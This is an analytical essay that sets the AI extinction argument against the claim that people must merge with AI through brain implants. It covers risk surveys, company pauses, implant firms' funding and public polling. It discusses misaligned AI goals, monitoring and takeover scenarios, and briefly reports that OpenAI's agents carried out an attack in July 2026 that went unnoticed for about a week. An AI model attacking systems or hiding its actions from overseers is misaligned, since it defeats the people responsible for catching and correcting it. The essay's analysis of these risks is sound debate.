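Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives both an argument and a remedy. According to the International Business Times summary, they claim that nothing will stop AI at the human level, and that the goals its makers specify in training will not be the ones that matter once it can rewrite itself. They also point out that engineers "grow" these systems instead of designing them in detail, so nobody can inspect an AI's plan. They conclude that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die.

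Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty depends heavily on their claim about goals. A system that can rewrite itself might have good reason to keep its current goals, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. This would be reassuring if training had given it good goals. They need to show that present training methods would almost never produce good goals, which is a much stronger claim than that these methods sometimes fail.

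A second public statement went beyond a warning and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported doing so. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures.

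The statement's signatories agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. Russell, who also signed, called the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". It would allow superintelligence once people knew how to control it, without requiring anyone to be augmented first.

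In September 2026, a new round of warnings came from inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, the Los Angeles Times reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

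Others gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These estimates cover different periods and conditions. A person's estimate of the risk with no deadline should be higher than their estimate for the next ten years. Williams's figure is for a world in which nobody slows down, so he could consistently give a much lower one for a world that did. Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The figures are best read as a sign of how worried these people are.

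### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys reach researchers who would not announce their estimate of the risk on social media. AI Impacts has run the best-known series since 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes its 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

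The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes the newest round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and 10 per cent replied. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

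Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a more recent, much smaller survey. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

| Respondents | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
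| AI researchers, December 2024 (1,580 in the survey) | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Much the same, with a condition added | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, October 2026 (103) | Whether self-improving AI is a major risk within five years | Very plausible 30.4%, somewhat 33.3%, not at all 7.8% | Playtech |

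The AI Impacts question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the results are not estimates of extinction alone. A respondent could answer 50 per cent while expecting machines to rule over a healthy and growing human population. When Musk and Altman argue for merging, they also usually describe something closer to disempowerment, and talk more often about people being left behind or enslaved than about everyone dying.

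Because the response rate was low, the share of all invited researchers who would give a probability of 10 per cent or more could be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if none of those who ignored the invitation would, to about 95 per cent, if all of them would. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey may overstate concern if worried people were more willing to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes the Harvard audience as self-selected, which could bias its results in a similar way. The survey may also understate concern, because researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and AI Impacts probably reached too few of them.

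People can take the danger seriously and still worry more about other risks. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent of respondents thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a different study, of more than 4,000 researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

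The researchers also disagreed about slowing down. Asked in 2024 what pace would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster development, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI, though this may be the same Cybernews survey, which had a small sample.

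### Researchers who are not convinced

Some researchers consider extinction by AI implausible. Their reasons, according to Bengio and colleagues, include the views that AI will never develop the necessary abilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The second reason is stronger for a single misbehaving system than for hundreds working together. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack by its agents to 11–13 July 2026, and the company worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. A week would be a long time to go without noticing a more capable system that was trying to hide, though a sceptic can reasonably point out that OpenAI did find out and that nobody died.

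Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some of the surveys' questions required respondents to assume that people will build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, an assumption that not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. This is a fair criticism of those questions, but the one about extinction refers only to "future AI advances", so a researcher who thought such a machine impossible could answer zero.

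Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. They might be more worried if they knew the arguments. But people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety, so the views of those who know the arguments best are not neutral either.

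These doubts affect the merge claim differently. If AI never surpasses people, nobody needs to merge with it. If AI does surpass people but monitoring keeps it obedient, the extinction argument fails. The competitive version of the merge claim still stands in that case, because an obedient machine can take somebody's job.

### The two arguments side by side

Both arguments predict superhuman AI, and both treat it as a danger. They differ on nearly everything else.

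| | Extinction argument | Merge claim |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI surpass people? | Yes, unless people prevent it | Yes, and nobody can prevent it |
| Why is it dangerous? | Its goals may not be the intended ones | It will outcompete or dominate people |
| Who is in danger? | Everyone | Mainly people who have not merged |
| What would help? | Alignment, regulation or a halt | Joining the machines |
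| Who has to act? | AI companies and governments | Each person |

The disagreement about who is in danger greatly affects the remedy. An engineered virus would kill a woman with a brain implant as easily as her neighbour without one. If the AI in her implant had the wrong goals, she might be in more danger than her neighbour.

A simple formula shows what merging would have to do to prevent extinction. Let *a* be the chance that AI far surpasses people, *m* the chance that its goals are badly wrong if it does, and *c* the chance that it then escapes correction and kills everyone. The overall risk is

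a × m × c

With the invented values 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the risk is 0.096, or about 10 per cent. Someone who accepted the first two values but trusted monitoring more might set *c* at 0.03 and get about 1 per cent. People can therefore agree on most of the argument and still reach results that differ tenfold.

The formula does not include merging. Merging would reduce the risk if it lowered *m* or *c*, but so would better training, better monitoring or tighter limits on what AI systems may control. A halt would lower *a*. To conclude from the extinction argument that people *must* merge, one would have to show that merging lowers the risk and that the other methods cannot lower it enough.

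The claim that humans must merge with AI doesn't depend on the extinction argument. Kurzweil recommended merging even though he expected AI to turn out well, and nearly all of his reasons would still apply if there were no chance of extinction.

Musk told Axios in 2018 that regulation, one of the alternatives to merging, would probably fail because governments regulate in a "slow and linear" way while AI is an "exponential threat". He may be right about governments, but implants also have to go through years of medical trials, and the same governments decide when companies may sell them.

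### What happened to the apes

People on both sides compare humans facing superhuman AI to apes facing humans. Musk did so in his 2018 interview with Axios. Russell calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible*.

The comparison with gorillas does show that a more intelligent species can ruin a less intelligent one without malice, and that being physically stronger is no protection. Most people rather like gorillas. People made them rare unintentionally, in pursuit of timber, farmland and meat, because they were much better than gorillas at getting what they wanted.

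However, gorillas did not build humans or have any say in what humans would want. People build AI systems, and can test them, retrain them or decline to build them. The comparison shows what may happen when a more capable species has goals that leave others out, but not that AI will have such goals. That claim is the second step of the extinction argument and needs its own evidence.

Humans took over gorillas' land partly because they were more intelligent, but also because they worked in large groups and passed on tools and knowledge. A clever person alone in a forest is no great threat to gorillas. AI systems might work together in this way, since a company can run thousands of copies that share what they learn, but an AI that was only more intelligent than a person might not be able to take over anything.

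Gorillas still exist, so they are better evidence that a species can lose control of its future than that it will die out. However, humans have driven many other species to extinction.

The gorilla comparison is awkward for people who want to merge with AI. It is hard to see how linking gorillas' brains to human brains would have saved their forest. Gorillas survive today partly because some humans care about and protect them. The equivalent for humans would be an AI that cared about people, which alignment researchers are trying to build. Halting AI development would be equivalent to humans never having evolved, which would have protected gorillas best.

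The Neanderthals are a closer analogy to merging. They had children with *Homo sapiens*, and many people alive today carry a little of their DNA, but the Neanderthals still died out tens of thousands of years ago.

### "This probably cannot be stopped"

The merge claim depends on the premise that nobody can stop AI, because otherwise people could avoid the danger without merging. In his 2017 essay, Altman wrote that the process of people and AI changing each other "probably cannot be stopped". He reasoned that scientific advances "eventually" happen if the laws of physics allow them.

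The word "eventually" weakens the argument. Even if somebody is bound to build superhuman AI within 200 years, it does not follow that anybody has to build it by 2030. Researchers might use a delay of even twenty years to learn how to make AI safe, and then people would have much less reason to merge. Altman's reasoning supports the prediction that superhuman AI will arrive one day, but the claim that humans must merge with AI also requires it to arrive before any other remedy is ready.

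In 2026 Altman's own company, OpenAI, showed that it could slow down. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit reported in *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* that OpenAI also postponed the release of a more powerful model.

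Amodei went further in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Leading researchers also published a joint article asking politicians to oversee AI that improves itself. Altman's support for pacing AI implies that he thinks people can affect its speed.

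But these pauses were temporary, and the one company that made them paused because of problems with its own systems. Yeni Akit reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models to compete for customers, and that the Trump administration was pressing the industry to stay ahead of China. The evaluators that both companies promised might make AI development safer without slowing it.

A pause by one company also does little to stop the others. If ten developers each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back for a year, the chance of all ten doing so would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. In reality, a company is more likely to hold back if it can see its rivals doing the same, so a verified agreement could achieve more than ten separate promises.

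Irving does not accept this as an excuse. He said companies add to their responsibility by presenting the situation as only a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally if they wanted to. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, said senior people at the laboratories see themselves as the good side and think things would be worse if they stopped. That belief could be true of any one company, but when every company believes it about itself, they all keep going, and their own decisions make AI look unstoppable.

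Voluntary restraint may also make a general halt less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters expected governments to hold off on restrictions because the companies were already restraining themselves. Others expected early restrictions because they took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level.

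An international halt would have to be enforced. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries that broke limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres, according to the International Business Times. Many people would think that too dangerous, and governments unwilling to use force might have to rely on inspections and trade restrictions. A lasting halt would therefore be very hard to arrange, but far from impossible, and the 2026 pauses make it harder to argue that companies have no choice.

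### Why people confuse the two arguments

Listeners understandably conflate the two arguments, because the same people make both. Altman recommended merging in 2017 and signed the extinction statement in 2023. That year he also described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Torres presents this remark alongside the essay on merging as if they were parts of one argument. In a 2018 interview, Musk both called AI an existential threat and described Neuralink's plans for symbiosis.

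Musk has recommended merging with AI, but he has also supported the mainstream remedy. In March 2023 he signed a letter seeking a pause in AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). By July 2025 he was saying that AI would most likely be good for humanity. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, quotes him as adding that even if it was not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

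The two arguments also share some history. Vinge listed brain-computer links among the ways the human era might end, and Bostrom wrote about both transhumanism and existential risk. Torres describes Yudkowsky as a former collaborator of Kurzweil's.

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a critique of this shared history, in which they grouped the movements under the acronym TESCREAL. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the belief that a technological singularity is coming and that people should help it go well), cosmism (which looks forward to minds spreading through space), rationalism (here a modern movement devoted to clearer thinking), effective altruism (which tries to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements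 belong together, share roots in eugenics, and have helped drive the race to build AI with general human abilities.

Torres made a related charge in July 2026, writing that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley, from "doomers" (who expect AI to cause a catastrophe) to "accelerationists" (who want to build AI faster), agrees that "the future will be digital". On this view, both camps assume that humanity should want a digital future but disagree about how to reach it.

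Yudkowsky has described a happy future of digital people, and a permanent failure to become posthuman could count as an existential disaster under Bostrom's definition. Some people who warn about AI may therefore object only to the wrong successors replacing humans.

But the critique does not show that the extinction argument is wrong. Whether an AI's goals will match its makers' intentions depends on how the AI works, and a transhumanist can be right about that. Bengio and colleagues trace the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who were writing about intelligent machines before most of the seven movements existed.

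Grouping the movements together also hides their disagreements about what to do now. Torres says talk of a digital future helps make AI seem inevitable and persuade people that only today's technology elite can be trusted with it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against both conclusions, since they think nobody can safely build superintelligence with present methods and want governments to stop everyone from trying.

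Many people who accept the warning have no evident interest in a digital future. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the 2025 statement, called creating superintelligence "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and "completely unnecessary". He and a transhumanist could support the same prohibition as long as nobody knew how to control superintelligence, but they would disagree if somebody found out how.

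## How the claim is presented, who gains, and how audiences respond

Most people encounter the merge claim on a podcast, at a product launch or in a news story about a patient, rather than as a four-step argument. The speaker often runs a company in the field. These speakers make merging sound reasonable in three main ways, each of which starts with something true.

### "You're already a cyborg"

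Musk told Lex Fridman in 2024 that people were already cyborgs because they had phones and laptops, and Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had begun. If so, an implant is only a small further step. Bloomberg Law similarly describes experimental brain technology as a way to "streamline" the access smartphones already give to the digital world.

There is a good deal of truth in this. Someone who loses their phone may be unable to find their way home or remember their sister's number. It is also hard to see why the skin should be such an important boundary, since a phone may change its owner's thinking considerably and an implanted pacemaker doesn't change it at all.

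People use the comparison to recommend surgery, but it depends on stretching the word "cyborg" to include anyone with a phone. Most people have already merged in that wide sense without an operation, and owning a phone doesn't show that they have started to merge in the ordinary sense.

Calling both phone use and brain implants "merging" also hides differences that people care about. A phone's owner can switch it off, leave it at home or replace it without surgery. Pew Research Center's 2022 report *AI and Human Enhancement* found that 59 per cent of American adults surveyed would find widespread use of brain chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53 per cent would if the chips did not require surgery.

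### From patients to everyone else

Another way to present merging is to start with paralysed people and move on to healthy people. Sumner Norman of Merge Labs did this when he told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum" and that the technologies now restoring lost functions will "eventually create new functions if people want them". Neuralink's mission, as quoted by Pew Research Center, is to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs today and unlock human potential tomorrow".

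In 2019, Musk said Neuralink was meant to treat serious diseases and, in the long run, to give humanity a secure future alongside AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*.

Norman is right that there is no sharp line between treating people and enhancing them. A device that helped a 75-year-old remember names might count as treatment or enhancement, depending on how good her memory used to be. In Pew's survey, 64 per cent favoured using implants to treat mental decline in old age. Improvements in electrodes also benefit everyone who has them.

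However, the same technology can be worth having for one person but not another. Kenneth Shepard, who researches BCIs at Columbia University, told Axios that the US Food and Drug Administration approves an implant only if its benefits far outweigh its risks, and that surgery always carries a lot of risk. He thought the agency was much more likely to approve implants for paralysis or blindness.

A British survey shows how much an implant's purpose matters to the people who might get one. For *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (2025), El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues asked 806 adults which kinds of device they would personally consider for various purposes. The table gives the number and percentage of the 806 who would consider a device that required surgery.

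| Purpose of the implant | Would consider it |
|---|---|
| Complete paralysis | 632 (78%) |
| Partial paralysis | 489 (61%) |
| Dementia | 416 (52%) |
| Weakness in arms or legs | 174 (22%) |
| Better memory, attention or other mental abilities | 103 (13%) |

These answers do look like a continuum, but they fall steeply. The largest drop is between dementia and weak limbs, both medical problems. People seem to be weighing how badly they would need the implant, not just whether it counts as medicine. A convincing case for the use in the top row therefore does little to support the use in the bottom row.

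The respondents were a convenience sample, recruited mostly through an online panel, and 65 per cent of them had never heard of BCIs. The percentages might be quite different in the country as a whole.

Other people in the field aim only to help patients. Krishna Shenoy, who developed BCIs at Stanford, said he was working for people with "the worst afflictions and the most need", according to Stanford University's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*. Tom Oxley, the head of Synchron, said in Engadget's *Synchron's BCI implants may help paralyzed patients reconnect with the world*, "We're not building a BCI to control Spotify or to watch Netflix." Oxley also has an interest in this position, because his implant carries less information than rival implants and would be harder to sell as a way to keep up with AI.

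Norman's phrase "if people want them" also presents augmentation as optional. Even if everything he said is true, it gives no reason to think that healthy people must accept augmentation.

### A free choice, unless you want to keep up

The last approach is to promise people a choice and then tell them what will happen if they refuse. At Neuralink's 2019 launch, Musk said that merging was not mandatory. Moments later, he said that people would be left behind even if AI turned out to be benign.

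Someone can honestly say both that merging is optional and that refusing will make life harder. Nobody is obliged to learn to read, but an adult who never learns will have a hard life, and it is not a threat to tell him so. Many people already expect this kind of pressure. In Pew's survey of American adults, 60 per cent thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became widespread, and 78 per cent said they would not want one themselves. At least 38 per cent must therefore hold both views.

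The promise leaves unclear whether people without implants would be left behind by AI or by other people with implants. If by AI, an implant helps only if it lets people keep pace with AI, which is in doubt. If by other people, nobody is left behind until the implants sell, and the company selling them helps create the pressure to get one. Musk has some control over that pressure because he has some control over whether Neuralink ever sells implants to healthy people.

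"Left behind" also makes the problem sound like one each customer has to solve alone. It leaves out laws that might protect people who refuse to merge, and the possibility of making AI safe for people who haven't merged with it.

### The companies and their investors

Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025 at a valuation of about $9 billion, in a round led by ARK Invest, Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund, according to Sonsöz's *Neuralink’ten Tarihi Adım*, a Turkish news report. In July 2026, 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机接口公司Neuralink估值增长四倍，达420亿美元*, a Chinese account of a *Business Insider* story, reported that recent share sales had valued the company at between $29 billion and $42 billion. Some would-be buyers had offered prices that implied a valuation of nearly $60 billion.

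In those sales, employees and early investors sold shares they already owned, so the money did not go to Neuralink. The prices are also rough guides to the company's value, because its shares do not trade continuously on a public market. DefiLlama, a website that tracks financial assets, valued Neuralink at $55.8 billion on 20 November 2026. But it lists the 2025 funding round at $486.75 million, well below the $650 million reported elsewhere, so its estimate may be unreliable.

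Merge Labs raised its $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI reportedly made the largest investment, though Dazed noted that the companies had not disclosed how much it was. Simplify's *Merge Labs*, a jobs page that quotes TechCrunch, gives a valuation of $850 million. The investors bought about 30 per cent of the company if that figure includes the new money, or about 23 per cent if it does not.

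Two other implant companies raised money that autumn. Precision Neuroscience raised $250 million at a valuation of just over $1 billion, in a round co-led by the hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman, according to Dina's *'The brain can recover': Ackman backs Precision Neuroscience* (2026). Science Corporation, co-founded by Neuralink's former president Max Hodak, raised $400 million. Its main product, the sight-restoring implant, is already on sale in Germany, according to Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026).

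| Company | Latest reported round | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | $650 million, 2025 | About $9 billion; $29–42 billion in later share sales | Sonsöz; 凤凰网 |
| Science Corporation | $400 million, November 2026 | $3.5 billion | Technopolis News |
| Precision Neuroscience | $250 million, September 2026 | Just over $1 billion | Dina |
| Merge Labs | $252 million, January 2026 | $850 million | Simplify |

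Investors will evidently fund medical implants that don't promise to help people keep up with AI. But Merge Labs had only a couple of dozen employees and no device when it raised about as much in its first round as Precision did in its fourth. Buyers of Neuralink shares valued the company at eight to twelve times as much as Science Corporation, which has a product on the market.

The difference may reflect more than what investors will pay for merging. *Business Insider* attributed the rise in Neuralink's price to demand for anything connected with Musk, especially after his rocket company SpaceX sold shares to the public. Investors may also expect Neuralink to sell a lot of medical implants.

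Musk and Altman each have roles in both AI companies and companies that aim to connect brains to computers. Musk founded Neuralink and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also a founder of Merge Labs "in a personal capacity", according to OpenAI. That phrase separates his two roles, but OpenAI still invested in a company in which its chief executive has a personal role. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who approved the investment or how large Altman's stake is.

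OpenAI plans to work with Merge Labs on AI models for brain-computer interfaces, which OpenAI says will give "anyone" a natural way to interact with AI. A successful implant would therefore bring customers to AI companies as well as to its maker.

The Core Memory reporter who had the exclusive on Merge Labs' launch also had a connection to the company, and disclosed having introduced Altman to Norman around September 2024. The reporter was still critical, writing frankly in the same article about how little of the technology exists.

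### Selling protection from your own product

Critics can fairly point out that Musk and Altman warn about a danger their AI companies help create, and that each has another company developing a remedy. Musk himself linked the danger to the remedy in July 2020, when he tweeted "If you can't beat em, join em" and called it Neuralink's mission statement.

The charge fits Altman less well. He made his starkest warnings in 2016 and 2017, long before Merge Labs launched, and OpenAI's announcement of its investment mentions no danger. His co-founder Alex Blania pitched the device to Core Memory without appealing to fear, saying he thinks it is as important as human-level AI because people will need it to be more creative and to understand things better. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) criticises many of Altman's statements for sounding like "hustles" or "pitches".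 Its example is "The Gentle Singularity", which it criticises for being too cheerful.

Evidence also suggests that both men believed in the danger before they had a remedy to sell. By Axios's account, Musk had been warning about AI for about two years when he launched Neuralink in 2016. Altman had been talking about merging for nearly a decade when Merge Labs was announced, although he was already helping to run OpenAI, which builds AI, when he started talking about it.

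A person may come to believe something for good reasons and keep believing it because his fortune depends on it. Recommending something that earns him nothing is better evidence of sincerity. In July 2026, while Neuralink's price was climbing, Musk's safety proposal in his interview with *The Economist* was that rival laboratories should check one another's models. If he had only wanted to sell implants, he would probably have recommended them instead.

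Merging is still an unusually convenient remedy for both men. Halting AI development would cost their AI companies a great deal. Successful alignment would let those companies continue but give people less reason to buy an implant. Merging would let the AI companies continue and give the implant companies a market.

None of this shows that the merge claim is false. A locksmith profits from burglary, but burglars exist, and anyone who doubts it can look up the crime figures. What an interest does change is how much weight to give somebody's word. The usual way to calculate this is

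odds after hearing the advice = odds before × P(advice if true) / P(advice if false)

Suppose an independent doctor would recommend implants 80 per cent of the time if people needed them and 20 per cent of the time if they didn't. Her recommendation multiplies the odds that people need implants by four, so a listener who thought the chance was 50 per cent should raise it to 80. A salesman might recommend them 95 per cent of the time if people needed them and 90 per cent if they didn't. His recommendation should move the same listener from 50 per cent to only about 51, but it is not evidence that people don't need implants.

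A speaker's financial interest matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. For example, few outsiders know enough about what Neuralink can build to judge Musk's prediction that implants might reach a megabit per second within five years. The interest matters much less when anyone can check the argument. Altman's claim that two dominant species will fight has the same weaknesses whether or not he owns part of Merge Labs.

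A similar dispute surrounds warnings of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the charge that such warnings create hype, attract investment and so distract people from the harm AI does now. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made people worry. But it accepts that executives can cause a distraction when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. That criticism is about what the executives do, so it holds whatever their reasons for warning people.

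### What people say about brain chips

Pew's survey remains the most detailed evidence on what the public thinks of implants for healthy people. Pew asked 10,260 American adults about computer chip implants that would let people process information more quickly and accurately. Thirteen per cent thought their widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56 per cent thought it would be a bad idea, and 31 per cent were not sure. Twenty per cent would want an implant themselves.

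Sixty-two per cent of respondents thought the chips would probably or definitely make people more productive at work, but only 24 per cent thought they would improve people's decisions. This fits the experiments on human-AI teams. Fifty-seven per cent expected the chips to widen the gap between rich and poor, and 83 per cent wanted stricter testing than medical devices now get.

Support depended heavily on what the chip was for. Seventy-seven per cent favoured using one to help paralysed people move, and 8 per cent opposed it. Twenty-five per cent favoured using one to search the internet by thought, the use closest to merging with a chatbot, and 42 per cent opposed it.

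Summaries can overstate how favourable these results are. Vanian's (2022) *Fortune* article, *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reported that six in ten Americans would consider a chip they could turn on and off. The survey had found only that an off switch would make widespread use *more acceptable* to them. Someone could find the chips more acceptable with an off switch and still refuse to have one implanted.

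Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in 2016. It introduced the question by saying that implants were being developed for people with an illness or disability, "but in the future" might be available to healthy individuals. Norman and Neuralink also move from patients to healthy people in this way. About two-thirds of respondents still said they would not want an implant. The later figure was 78 per cent, but the wording had changed too much to be sure that opinion had also changed.

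Willingness to have a brain implant varies widely between countries. In February 2024, soon after Neuralink's first human implant, YouGov asked people in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain if the technology reached the market. One in five said they would, including 25 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women. The figure was 11 per cent in both the United States and Britain, 35 per cent in Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, and 38 per cent in India. India's sample was urban and Indonesia's was online, which may explain some of the enthusiasm there.

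Pew described a benefit of implants, while YouGov's published account mentions no particular benefit. The difference between Pew's 20 per cent and YouGov's later 11 per cent for the United States therefore does not show that Americans had become less favourable to implants.

El-Osta and colleagues also asked what would put people off an implant. The most common answers were the risk of the operation (595 of the 806) and the cost (541). About 30 per cent worried that an implant might alter their personality. When the purpose was to improve mental abilities, 390 people would consider a device that needed no surgery, nearly four times as many as would consider an implant. Merge Labs hopes eventually to do without surgery.

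None of these surveys included the merge claim. Their questions were about a chip that would be useful, whereas Musk has described one that might save people from being left behind or destroyed. Someone who wouldn't have brain surgery to think faster might well have it to survive, but only if she believed that the danger was real and that the operation would protect her. Nobody in these surveys had to consider either question.

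### Religious and disabled people

Religious Americans are the most opposed to implants for healthy people. In Pew's survey, 68 per cent of those with high religious commitment called widespread use a bad idea for society and 7 per cent called it a good one. Among those with low commitment, the figures were 44 and 20 per cent.

Pew also asked people which of two statements was closer to their view: that brain chips were "meddling with nature", or that humans always try to better themselves and this would be no different. Eighty-one per cent of highly religious people and 79 per cent of white evangelical Protestants chose the first, while 61 per cent of atheists chose the second.

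A person who thinks chips cross a line will not change her mind because a faster one comes out. She might accept crossing the line to save lives, but a choice between two statements could not show whether she would. Religion does not explain all the reluctance either. Two-thirds of the British respondents described themselves as atheists, yet only 13 per cent of the whole sample would consider an implant to improve their minds.

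Disabled people have a different stake in this debate because they are the ones who have the implants. Most survey respondents can only imagine what they would want if they were paralysed. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (2026) quotes T15, a trial participant with paralysis, as saying it was important not to be "a statistic or a theory, but a real person" doing real things with the technology. He added, "I really want to not be special for much longer."

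Other disabled people may see it differently, but T15 hopes that people who need such a device will be able to get one. That hope has nothing to do with keeping up with AI. Speakers who use patients to introduce a future for healthy people risk treating those patients as a theory, which T15 did not want to be.

The ambition to sell implants to everyone may help patients, since investors who share it are paying for devices that patients can use now. It could also hurt them if a company with millions of healthy customers lost interest in a few thousand patients, because someone who speaks through an implant needs the company to keep repairing and updating it for years.

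### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments run between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people online, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

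The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

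Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of the immediate harms did not consistently fall, as they should have if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

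In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

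This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people who read about extinction stop caring about deepfakes and lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about people who hear such warnings every week for years, because the participants answered after reading five headlines. Ministers also have limited time, so extinction warnings could draw their attention from other problems even if voters can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that the experiments do not settle whether these warnings influence research funding or what regulators pay attention to.

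Hoes and Gilardi did not test merge claims either, and people might respond to those quite differently. A headline about extinction describes a danger without offering a remedy, whereas the merge claim includes one that each person could buy. It might therefore make people more willing to have an implant and less interested in regulating AI. It might also put them off both, if they decided the speaker was only trying to sell them something.

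Researchers could test how audiences respond by warning three groups of the same danger, then proposing an implant to the first, an international treaty to the second and no remedy to the third. They could ask all three groups about implants and regulation, and repeat the experiment with and without telling people that the speaker owned an implant company.
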